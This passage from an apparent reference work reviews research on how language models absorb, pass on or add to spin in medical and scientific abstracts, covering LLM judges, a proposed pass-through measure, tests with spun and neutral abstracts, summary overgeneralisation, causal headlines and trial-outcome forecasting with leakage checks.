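Judges can also react to hedges whether or not they add anything. In the same research, two models reviewed paragraphs that other models had revised to meet reviewers' likely concerns. When Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications, soundness scores fell by an average of 1.1 points out of 10, although human checkers had found 36 of 60 such qualifications redundant. Part of the fall may reflect lost content. An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found that phrases expressing certainty or doubt easily distracted the judges it tested.

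A model used to judge inherited spin may share the bias it is supposed to score. If it has learned from thousands of abstracts that "as effective as" is a normal way to describe a null result, it will accept the phrase in another model's answer. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. James and colleagues found that leaving out any one of their eight models barely changed the average scores, but all eight could still make the same mistake.

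Researchers can test a judge on sentences whose correct labels they already know. Liao and colleagues tested the model that coded their sentences by planting unsupported qualifications in texts. The model flagged 97 percent of these qualifications, and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the planted claims and genuine limitations. However, planted sentences may be easier to classify than natural ones, so humans would still need to check a sample of the claims under study.

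### Choosing a yardstick for the evidence

None of these instruments measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the world. To judge that, a researcher needs a source less exposed to spin than ordinary abstracts. There are four main candidates.

| Yardstick | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registries | The primary outcome that investigators declared and, for many trials, the results as plain numbers | They cover one trial at a time and do not say how to word the result |
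| Registered Reports | Findings that a journal agreed to publish whatever they turned out to be | There are few of them, and their authors may choose unusual questions |
| Large replications | A more precise estimate of an effect that an earlier study reported | The participants or procedures may differ from the original |
| Graded systematic reviews | The combined evidence on a question, with a rating of its certainty | They can miss unpublished trials, and reviews contain spin too |

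The choice of benchmark determines which bias the researcher measures. If the benchmark is the trial's own result for its registered primary outcome, any overstatement in the abstract is spin or selective reporting. If it is a review that also includes unpublished trials, the overstatement reflects publication bias as well. The trial's own result is the better benchmark for inherited spin in the strict sense, but the review is better for judging how badly a model's answer would mislead a patient, who wants to know whether a drug works and not what one trial found.

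Researchers also need a rule for turning an evidence grade into wording. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A researcher might decide that high certainty justifies "reduces", moderate "probably reduces" and low "may reduce". Researchers should fix this rule before anyone sees the model's answers.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) assembled 20,611 medical claims with evidence grades. The project shows how difficult it is to convert grades from different sources to one four-level scale. One source is the US Preventive Services Task Force, which evaluates screening and other preventive care. Its grades D and I both become "very low", but the task force gives a D when it recommends against a service and an I when the evidence is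 insufficient. A D justifies saying that a screening test does not help overall, while an I justifies saying only that we do not know whether it helps.

About 96 percent of the graded claims come from single trials. Tayebi Arasteh sorted these trials into three bands by their estimated risk of bias relative to other trials in the same database. A trial's band therefore shows how rigorous it was compared with the others, not how strong a claim its results justify.

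The same research suggests that asking a language model for the warranted strength of a claim would not work. Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models of up to 70 billion parameters to grade the claims. Six gave no usable grades, and the others had a median accuracy of 22 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model could hardly infer from one sentence which band a trial fell into, so the low accuracy counts less against the models, but it still gives no reason to trust a model's own grades as a standard.

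The date of an abstract also matters. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. An author who endorsed one of them earlier may have described the evidence of the time fairly, but the endorsement would look like spin if judged by today's evidence. The simplest solution is to choose questions on which the evidence has hardly changed, so that the old abstract and the model's current answer can be judged by the same standard.

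### A measure of pass-through

The following measure is this reference's own formalisation. For each claim *c*, let *w* be its warranted strength, *p* its published strength and *s* the strength with which the model states it closed-book. Across many claims, fit the line

*s* − *w* = *a* + *b*(*p* − *w*) + error

The left side is the model's overstatement, and *p* − *w* is the literature's. The slope *b*, or pass-through, is the share of the published overstatement that reappears in the model's claims. The constant *a* is the model's overstatement when the literature is accurate.

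The invented example below has four claims, each scored on a scale where 1 means no relation, 2 a correlation, 3 a conditional cause and 4 a cause. The model's scores are averages over several answers, so they can fall between levels.

| Claim | *w* | *p* | *s* | Literature's excess (*p* − *w*) | Model's excess (*s* − *w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
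| C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The literature states claims A and C accurately, but the model still overstates them by half a level, so *a* = 0.5. The literature overstates claims B and D by two levels, and the model overstates them by one and a half. The model's overstatement is therefore one level greater where the literature's is two levels greater, so *b* = 0.5. Of the model's one and a half levels of overstatement on claim D, one level is associated with the published spin and half a level is not.

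A *b* of 0 would mean that the model's overstatement has no relation to the spin on each topic, and a *b* of 1 would mean that the model reproduces all the spin. Values above 1 would mean that the model amplifies it. Rewarding confidence in post-training would tend to raise *a*. But *a* could also contain inherited spin, because a model that has read many spun abstracts might learn to write assertively about everything, including topics with a careful literature. This general habit would not show up in *b*, so researchers would have to detect it by comparing *a* across models trained on different corpora.

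The published strength should reflect the text the model learned from. If most of the text about a finding is news coverage, scoring only the abstract will give the wrong *p*. The model's score also depends on the prompt. Liao and colleagues gave models paragraphs to revise. The models weakened or narrowed 3 to 11 percent of the claims when asked only to polish, but 14 to 33 percent under most of the prompts that mentioned peer review. Those prompts included the text, but closed-book answers may shift in the same way, so the questions should be neutral and varied. The scale must also allow *s* to fall below *w*, since a model can understate a finding.

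Three statistical problems could produce a positive *b* without any inheritance. First, weak evidence leaves more room for exaggeration. Suppose authors state every claim at level 4, and a model does the same for unrelated reasons. Then *p* − *w* and *s* − *w* are always equal, and *b* is 1. Comparing claims with the same warranted strength but different published strength, such as A and B, avoids this problem.

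Second, *w* appears on both sides of the equation, so errors in *w* make the two sides rise and fall together. If these errors are random and account for a share *r* of the variance in *p* − *w*, the estimated slope will be roughly *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If *r* is 0.25, a model with no pass-through would appear to have a *b* of 0.25. Third, if one judge scores both the literature and the model's answers, its mistakes on a topic may raise both *p* and *s*. Using separate coders for the two would reduce this problem.

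Even a perfectly measured *b* would only be a correlation. A heavily promoted drug may have both spun abstracts and enthusiastic advertising, and the model could have learned its optimism from the advertising. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. They found that words expressing certainty or doubt that were common in several text collections also tended to be common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53, but they could not tell whether the models had trained on those collections.

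Researchers could solve this problem by randomly choosing which claims appear in spun form in a model's training text. Promoted drugs would then be split about equally between the spun and unspun claims, so any remaining difference in *s* could be attributed to the spin. This requires control over the training text, which researchers lack when they survey finished models.

### Sounding certain, assigning high probability and being wrong

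The pass-through formula concerns how strong a claim is. This is different from how sure the text sounds, how much probability the model assigns to the words, and whether the claim is false, though the four are easy to confuse.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured how certain each answer sounded with the certainty estimator, and the model's confidence with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Across 15,000 answers from six models, how certain the text sounded had almost no correlation with this probability or with two measures of factual support. A low probability does not necessarily mean low confidence, because when a fact can be phrased in ten ways, the model has to divide its probability among them. Comparing the probabilities of an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same sentence avoids part of this problem.

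To compare confidence with correctness, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They group answers by the confidence the model states, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model says it is 90 percent sure of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 30 points. For confidence in words, Ulmer and colleagues use a statistic called Yule's Y. In its standard form it is

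*Y* = (√(*AD*) − √(*BC*)) / (√(*AD*) + √(*BC*))

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that contain a phrase such as "I am sure", and *C* and *D* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that contain a hedge. A value of 1 means that the model sounds sure only when it is right and hedges only when it is wrong. If 40 of 50 confident answers are right and 40 of 50 hedged answers are wrong, *Y* is 0.6. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, since replaced, in different imagined settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. Both measures varied widely with the setting.

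Neither statistic measures overstatement, because a claim can exceed its evidence and still turn out to be true. If a later trial showed that fulvestrant is as effective as anastrozole in these patients, a model's answer making that claim would be scored as correct, even though the 2002 trial did not justify it. Conversely, an answer from a model trained before one of the medical practices was overturned could have described the evidence fairly and been wrong.

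## Tests in which the model has the study text in front of it

Researchers can give a model the text of a study, change the wording, and see whether the model's answer changes. These tests are much easier to run than tests of inheritance because they don't require any knowledge of the training corpus. They measure either how susceptible a model is to spin in the supplied text or how much overstatement it adds when it rewrites that text.

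### Spun and neutral versions of the same trial

Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 experiment by Boutron's group, including the fulvestrant pair. All the pairs describe cancer trials with null primary outcomes. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Seven were commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight were general open models, and seven were science-tuned medical models.

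Yun and colleagues first tested whether models could detect spin. They defined spin in the prompt, gave examples, and asked whether an abstract contained any. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The models averaged 67 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 percent and GPT-4o Mini 85 percent, while some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. The science-tuned models averaged 63 percent, about the same as the general open models.

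For the second task, Yun and colleagues asked the models how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version. The gap ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, two small science-tuned models that sometimes failed to return a number. Being good at detecting spin did little to prevent this effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised nearly all the spin when asked about it, but its ratings still differed by 2.50 points between the two versions.

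The average gap was 3.09 for the commercial models, 3.41 for the science-tuned models and 3.61 for the general open models. Extra training on medical papers therefore made no obvious difference, although these averages mix models of different sizes from different developers.

The third task was to explain each abstract to a fifth grader. Three of the models then rated the summaries the same way they had rated the abstracts. The gaps between the two versions were 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.50 on the original abstracts), 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini (3.57) and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B (4.40). The gaps were therefore almost the same in the summaries as in the abstracts.

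For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun and a neutral abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia. When given the spun abstract, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but then added that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival". When given the neutral abstract, it wrote that Treatment A was no better than the regular medicine. A faithful summary of a spun abstract will contain spin, so the summaries show that models pass spin on but not that they add any. Yun and colleagues did not ask lay readers to rate the summaries, so the effect on people is unknown.

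### Are the models more gullible than clinicians?

Yun and colleagues conclude that language models are more susceptible to spin than human experts, whose ratings of spun and neutral abstracts differed by only 0.71 points. That figure comes from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014), a randomised trial of 300 clinicians. Half received one spun abstract and half received one neutral abstract, and none were told the hypothesis. The clinicians had published trials, worked on them as investigators, or reviewed French grant applications.

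The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average ratings of 3.6 for spun abstracts and 2.9 for neutral ones, with a wide confidence interval for the difference (0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians who read a spun abstract also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, although the trials were the same. Some may have noticed that something was wrong with the abstract.

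Although that interval is wide, 21 of the 22 models had gaps above its upper end. But a larger gap does not always mean a model read less well, because the neutral versions state the null result outright and often add data, as in the fulvestrant pair. A reader who takes in every sentence should rate the treatment lower after reading the neutral versions than after reading the spun ones.

The two versions in another pair, about an addition to colposcopy (an examination of the cervix), differ even more. In the extracts that Yun and colleagues print, the spun version reports that the addition found more disease in women with mildly abnormal test results, 14.4 against 11.4 percent (P = .035, one-sided). The neutral version gives the result for all the women, 21.8 against 19.9 percent (P = .143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the spun version and 3 after reading the neutral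 one. Careful human readers who each saw only one version might give similar ratings, because the two versions present different evidence.

The clinicians' small gap may mean that they saw through the spin, but they may also have skimmed the abstract or distrusted any abstract about an unnamed treatment. Their ratings were low for both versions, which left less room for a difference. To tell close reading from gullibility, researchers would need to know what rating the evidence for each treatment deserves, or use pairs of abstracts that report exactly the same results and differ only in wording.

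Clinicians may also be the wrong comparison for a chatbot that answers the public. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies, with and without spin. Ratings of benefit on a 0 to 10 scale differed by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal research, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for large randomised trials. These readers were much closer than the clinicians to the models in how much spin changed their ratings, although news stories and abstracts are not directly comparable.

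Close reading probably can't explain all of the gap in the models' ratings. AlpaCare 7B and OLMo 2 13B gave ratings about six points apart on a ten-point scale to two accounts of the same trial. The stronger commercial models' gaps were mostly between 2.5 and 3.6 points, and it is unclear how much of that was error.

### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of warning the models about spin. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier verdict on that question, or asked it to check for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. In all three cases, they also told the model to be more sceptical of spun abstracts.

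They then repeated the experiment on 150 more abstracts, all identified as spun by other researchers, from trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions Boutron's group had used.

| | 30 cancer pairs | 150 further pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at detecting spin | 67% | 60% |
| Gap in rated benefit, no warning | 3.38 | 1.99 |
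| Gap when told the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Gap when given the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Gap when the model looks for spin first | 1.14 | Reduced, but by less |

Having the models look for spin first worked best on the cancer trials and brought the average gap inside the clinicians' confidence interval. It reduced the gap for every model, including those that were poor at detecting spin. But a smaller gap does not show that the ratings became more accurate, since a model that gave every treatment a 2 would have no gap. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower after the spun version than after the neutral one.

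The warnings also helped less on the second set, where warnings based on a model's own verdict made no difference. This matters in practice because a user who asks about a new abstract has no correct label to supply.

Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps on the 150 pairs to the neutral versions, which GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in. It also seems to have worked from the abstracts alone, whereas the rewriters of the fulvestrant abstract added unfavourable results that the original had left out. If so, the gap of 1.99 may be closer to the effect of wording alone, and part of the 3.38 comes from the added data.

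### Finding a trial's main result

Other researchers have asked models a question with a definite answer, which avoids the problem of not knowing the correct rating. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint. Two of the researchers had already established that 146 trials had met it and 104 had not. With the title and full abstract, o1 was right for 97 percent of the trials, GPT-4o for 93 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 90 percent. With only the conclusions, o1's accuracy fell to 92 percent.

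For ten failed trials, o1 classified the result as a success from the conclusions alone but correctly as a failure from the whole abstract. In six of these, the conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. Another reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The last two named the winning treatment but did not say it was the control, so o1 treated it as the new one. The conclusions therefore misled o1 through something close to spin in eight of the 104 failed trials. Koechli and colleagues suggest that editors could use such changes in classification to find abstracts that need a closer look.

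These results are compatible with the large gaps that Yun and colleagues found, because the questions were different. The results section of an abstract usually shows whether a trial met its endpoint. Judging whether a treatment would benefit patients involves weighing secondary outcomes and side effects, and the authors' framing has more influence on that judgment. Koechli and colleagues also included failed trials whose authors reported them without spin.

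In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, the same group (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) later tested models from late 2025 on the same 250 trials. Given the title and abstract, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 classified 96 to 97 percent of trials correctly. The researchers then reversed the main result in each abstract and changed as little else as possible. The models' answers matched the altered abstract rather than the real result in 96 to 99 percent of cases.

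The models' memory of the articles played only a small part in their answers. When they saw only an article's DOI, the code that identifies it online, they were right 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always answering "positive". Adding the real DOI to an altered abstract lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The remaining errors leaned towards pessimism. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 99 percent of the trials that the researchers had rewritten as failures, but only 92 percent of those they had rewritten as successes. A model with a general bias towards good news would show the opposite pattern. The experiment does not test spin directly, because the altered abstracts clearly state a false result, whereas spin presents a true result in a misleading way.

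Models have more trouble when they must find the spin by comparing two descriptions. One example is outcome switching, in which researchers report a different main outcome from the one they declared. Ajdovec and colleagues asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether the declared and reported outcomes matched in 2,496 pairs. A declared outcome of "blood pressure" does not match a reported outcome of "systolic BP", which is narrower. "Log HbA1c" does match "glycaemic control", but recognising this requires knowing that HbA1c measures blood sugar.

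Combining the votes of three models gave an F1 score of 78 out of 100. Smaller models trained for the task had earlier scored 87 to 90, though on data that still contained duplicates. Stricter instructions could also make the results worse. When told to reject partly reported outcomes, Llama 3 became so strict that it found only a third of the true matches. Larger models would probably do better.

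The part of a paper that the model sees also matters. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly each article stated its main finding in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In fields other than the social sciences and humanities, the discussion tended to make the weakest claim. A search tool that can read only abstracts would therefore start from a stronger version of the findings. Because a language model produced the ratings, they share the weaknesses of other automated judgments.

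### How broadly models read a sentence

A single sentence can overstate a finding, so it helps to know how models interpret sentences on their own. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and biomedicine in three forms: as a generic (such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests").

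The 432 participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each participant saw one version of every finding and rated, on five-point scales, how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and collected 50 sets of responses from each.

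The table shows how the ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

| | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (may be chance) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious than laypeople, and both models were less cautious than laypeople. The largest difference was in credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated one point higher for generics than laypeople did.

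Putting a finding in the past tense also affected the groups differently. Across all participants, it lowered the rating of how widely the finding applied by 0.36 points. The drop was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople. For ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, the change in rating was 0.20 and 0.28 points more positive than for laypeople. Psychologists treated the past tense as a limit on the claim, and the models seem to have done so much less, if at all.

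Peters and colleagues asked people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among people, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests" and only 6 percent preferred the unhedged generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52 percent of its responses, and one explanation it gave was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it in only 4 percent, although it had rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had. A model that rates generics highly therefore does not necessarily prefer to write them.

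The models' ratings may not have been wrong. Peters and colleagues did not establish how far each finding generalises, and some of the 18 findings, including the one about statins, have a lot of evidence behind them. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research, and it is reasonable for a reader who knows that research to find the sentence more credible than a layperson does. Some participants may have rated how broad a sentence sounded rather than how far they believed it. Also, 50 responses from one model show how consistent that model is, not how far 50 independent readers would agree.

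### Summaries that go beyond their source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models broaden scientific claims when they summarise them. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The source texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

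They classified a text as generalised if any claim about results was generic, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide were better than placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people.

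Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The table shows the percentage of summaries that were generalised under each of three prompts. The first prompt asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
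| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Each figure is the percentage of summaries that were generalised minus the 20 percent of abstracts that already were. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 − 20), and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20).

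Asking models for accuracy raised the overall odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.90 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of generalised summaries fell from 31 to 24 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The accuracy prompt may also have produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include the one broad claim that was enough to class a summary as generalised.

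Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did help. Summaries at temperature 0 had 76 percent lower odds of being generalised than summaries at 0.7. At temperature 0 a model almost always picks its most probable next word, so the drop suggests that the broad wording was not always the most probable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were generalised twice as often as the original abstracts. The model broadened 22 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed only 2. If it were equally likely to do either, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Peters and Chin-Yee say that the Claude models did not overgeneralise, since the difference from the original texts was not statistically significant, but this goes too far for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate exceeded that of the abstracts by only 20 percentage points, compared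 with 69 points for LLaMA 3.3 70B on the same prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the specialists' summaries (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30 percent of the specialists' summaries were generalised, this odds ratio would imply about 68 percent of the models' summaries, which is about 2.3 times as many rather than 4.85.

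That comparison included no Claude model, and the human writers were probably more careful than most. Press officers, who have reasons to make research sound exciting, might have done worse than the specialists.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. A summary that repeated an overstated abstract would have passed their test. They found overstatement that the model added to texts that already contained some.

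### Causal headlines

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, found a model that compared well with press officers. The researchers gave three models 1,000 abstracts that reported meaningless correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. They asked each model to write a headline as a journalist would, and counted the headlines that implied a cause, with or without a hedge.

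GPT-4o Mini implied a cause in 35.4 percent of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5 percent. Carro and colleagues compare these rates with the 22 percent that Yu and colleagues found in 2020 for human-written press releases; only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was lower. When the prompt asked the models to write as senior researchers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell to 12.9 percent, while the other two were both close to 30 percent.

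The comparison depends on which human figure is used. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated causal claims in 33 percent of press releases about correlational studies. Against that figure, Gemini 1.5 Pro would also do better than the press officers, and GPT-4o Mini would do about as well. The press officers were also writing about real health research, where a causal link is often plausible. A model that recognises a correlation as absurd may avoid a causal claim that it would make about coffee and stroke, or it may make one as a joke. For example, the headline "Is Your Name Niko? It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock Prices!" was counted as causal.

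The abstracts' own wording had an inconsistent effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described only a correlation in 71.7 percent of its headlines for abstracts that used causal language, compared with 84.1 percent for abstracts that did not. GPT-4o Mini showed no such pattern, and wrote causal headlines slightly more often for abstracts that warned that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts with causal language.

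In another experiment, Carro and colleagues gave the models lists of 20 to 100 invented patient records instead of text written by a study's authors. Recovery was equally common with and without a drug, and the models had to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 0, but the average answers were 75 for GPT-4o Mini, 43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

People make the same kind of mistake in such experiments. The models may have failed to keep count across the records or assumed that a drug someone asks about probably works. Carro and colleagues concede that a 0 to 100 scale may not suit language models. Still, the records contained no spin, so a model can overstate a treatment's effect without any spun text in front of it.

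### Misreading a study without inheriting spin

Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for the broad summaries. Models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientists and journalists who do so, or post-training may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compared only assistants that had already been post-trained.

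The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek's rate of generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 percent when only the prompt changed, so the training text alone cannot explain that rise.

Differences between developers' models are harder to interpret. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, Claude 2 produced generalised summaries of 19 percent of the medical abstracts, and LLaMA 2 70B did so for 51 percent. The gap could come from post-training or from differences in the training text. Post-training would be the more likely cause if both models had learned from much the same public text, but their developers have not published the full training data.

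Good results on these tests do not rule out inherited spin either. The models that Windisch and colleagues tested followed the abstract even when it contradicted the real trial, so anything they had learned about that trial had little influence on their answers. An assistant could read every abstract correctly and still say, when asked without one, that fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole.

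## Tests in which the model answers from memory

Closed-book questions about published trials would be the most direct test of inherited spin, but in most closed-book research, models predict results instead, which tells us more about publication bias than about spin. A model trained on a literature in which experiments nearly always work should predict positive results too often, and larger effects than researchers go on to find.

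A forecaster can be inaccurate without leaning toward success or failure. Suppose that 40 of 100 trials succeed. A forecaster who gives every trial a 40 percent chance cannot tell which will succeed, but has no lean because the average forecast matches the success rate. Another forecaster might rank the trials almost perfectly but give an average forecast of 60 percent, which is a lean of 20 percentage points toward success. Most studies report accuracy and correlation, which do not show whether forecasts lean.

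If researchers compare the forecasts only with published results, a model that has fully absorbed publication bias will look well calibrated. To expose the bias, they need results from studies that journals would have filtered out.

### Lee's proposed experiments

Lee proposes testing this on 200 to 500 completed trials from the US government's trial registry, but reports no results. Several models would estimate each trial's chance of success from its original hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Lee expects them to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

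The proposed measures would need changing to show whether a model's forecasts are too high on average. One is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random successful trial above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast would not change the AUC. Another is the distribution of forecasts for the failed trials, but any unsure forecaster will give failed trials more than a zero chance of success and successful trials less than 100 percent. A better measure is the average forecast across all the trials minus the share that succeeded.

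A model could also pass the test despite being trained on a biased literature. Lee notes that more than 90 percent of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. A model trained on this statistic could predict suitably low success rates for drugs even if almost every abstract in its corpus reported a success.

Lee also proposes checking whether models make larger errors in medical fields with more publication bias. Researchers would measure the bias in each field by comparing the share of published results that are positive with the actual success rate in trial registries. Lee argues that a correlation between this bias and model error would show that the bias causes the error. The invented example below shows why a correlation might not be evidence of that cause.

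| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that succeed | 60% | 30% |
| Published trials that report success | 90% | 90% |
| Model's average forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Literature's excess | 30 points | 60 points |
| Model's excess | −10 points | +20 points |

This model has learned nothing from either field's literature and gives the same forecast in both, yet its excess is still higher in the field with more publication bias. To correct for this, as for pass-through, researchers should compare fields with similar success rates but different shares of positive publications.

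Another of Lee's proposed experiments would have models forecast the same trials with no extra context, with related successful trials, with related failures, with both, or with both and a label explaining each failure. The labels distinguish faulty methods, sound null results and failures that could be either. Lee predicts that showing only successes will make forecasts worse than showing nothing. The experiment would show how models respond to a biased selection of trials in the prompt, but not whether they absorbed such a bias in training.

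### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the prompt gives away a trial's outcome or the model recalls it from training. In either case, the forecast does not reveal the model's expectations. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked for both kinds in forecasts for 675 phase 3 cancer trials from the registry that Lee would use.

Fezzi asked whether each trial would finish or stop early, not whether the treatment would work. A trial that reached its planned end and showed no benefit counted as completed. Among the 434 stopped trials in the full dataset, the reported reason was related to efficacy in only 15.7 percent and was trouble recruiting patients in 28.1 percent.

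The number of patients enrolled, which appeared in the prompt, could reveal whether a trial had stopped or been completed. Once a trial has stopped, the registry shows how many patients had joined by then, not how many were planned. The median was 96 for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones.

To test for recall, Fezzi showed the models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked them to identify the trial. A model that returns the correct eight-digit registry number must have seen the trial before. The table shows how often each model did so, its average forecast, and its AUC without the enrolment figure. The last column covers 136 other trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped in or after December 2025, the month GPT-5.5's training data ended.

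| Model | Trials identified | Average forecast (75.4% completed) | AUC, 675 trials | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 65.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 71.4% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 67.3% | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The models did much worse on the later trials, perhaps because they could no longer rely on memory or because those trials were harder to predict. Memory does not seem to explain the differences between models. Claude's AUC was only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5's on trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen, but 0.24 higher on the 43 trials whose outcomes neither could have seen. Only 9 of those 43 trials stopped early, so the 0.24 figure is very uncertain.

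All four models underestimated how many trials would finish. Their recall errors also skewed towards failure, and 30 to 53 percent of the trials that a model recalled as stopped had been completed. This is the opposite of a bias towards success, although a model could underestimate recruitment and still overestimate how well drugs work.

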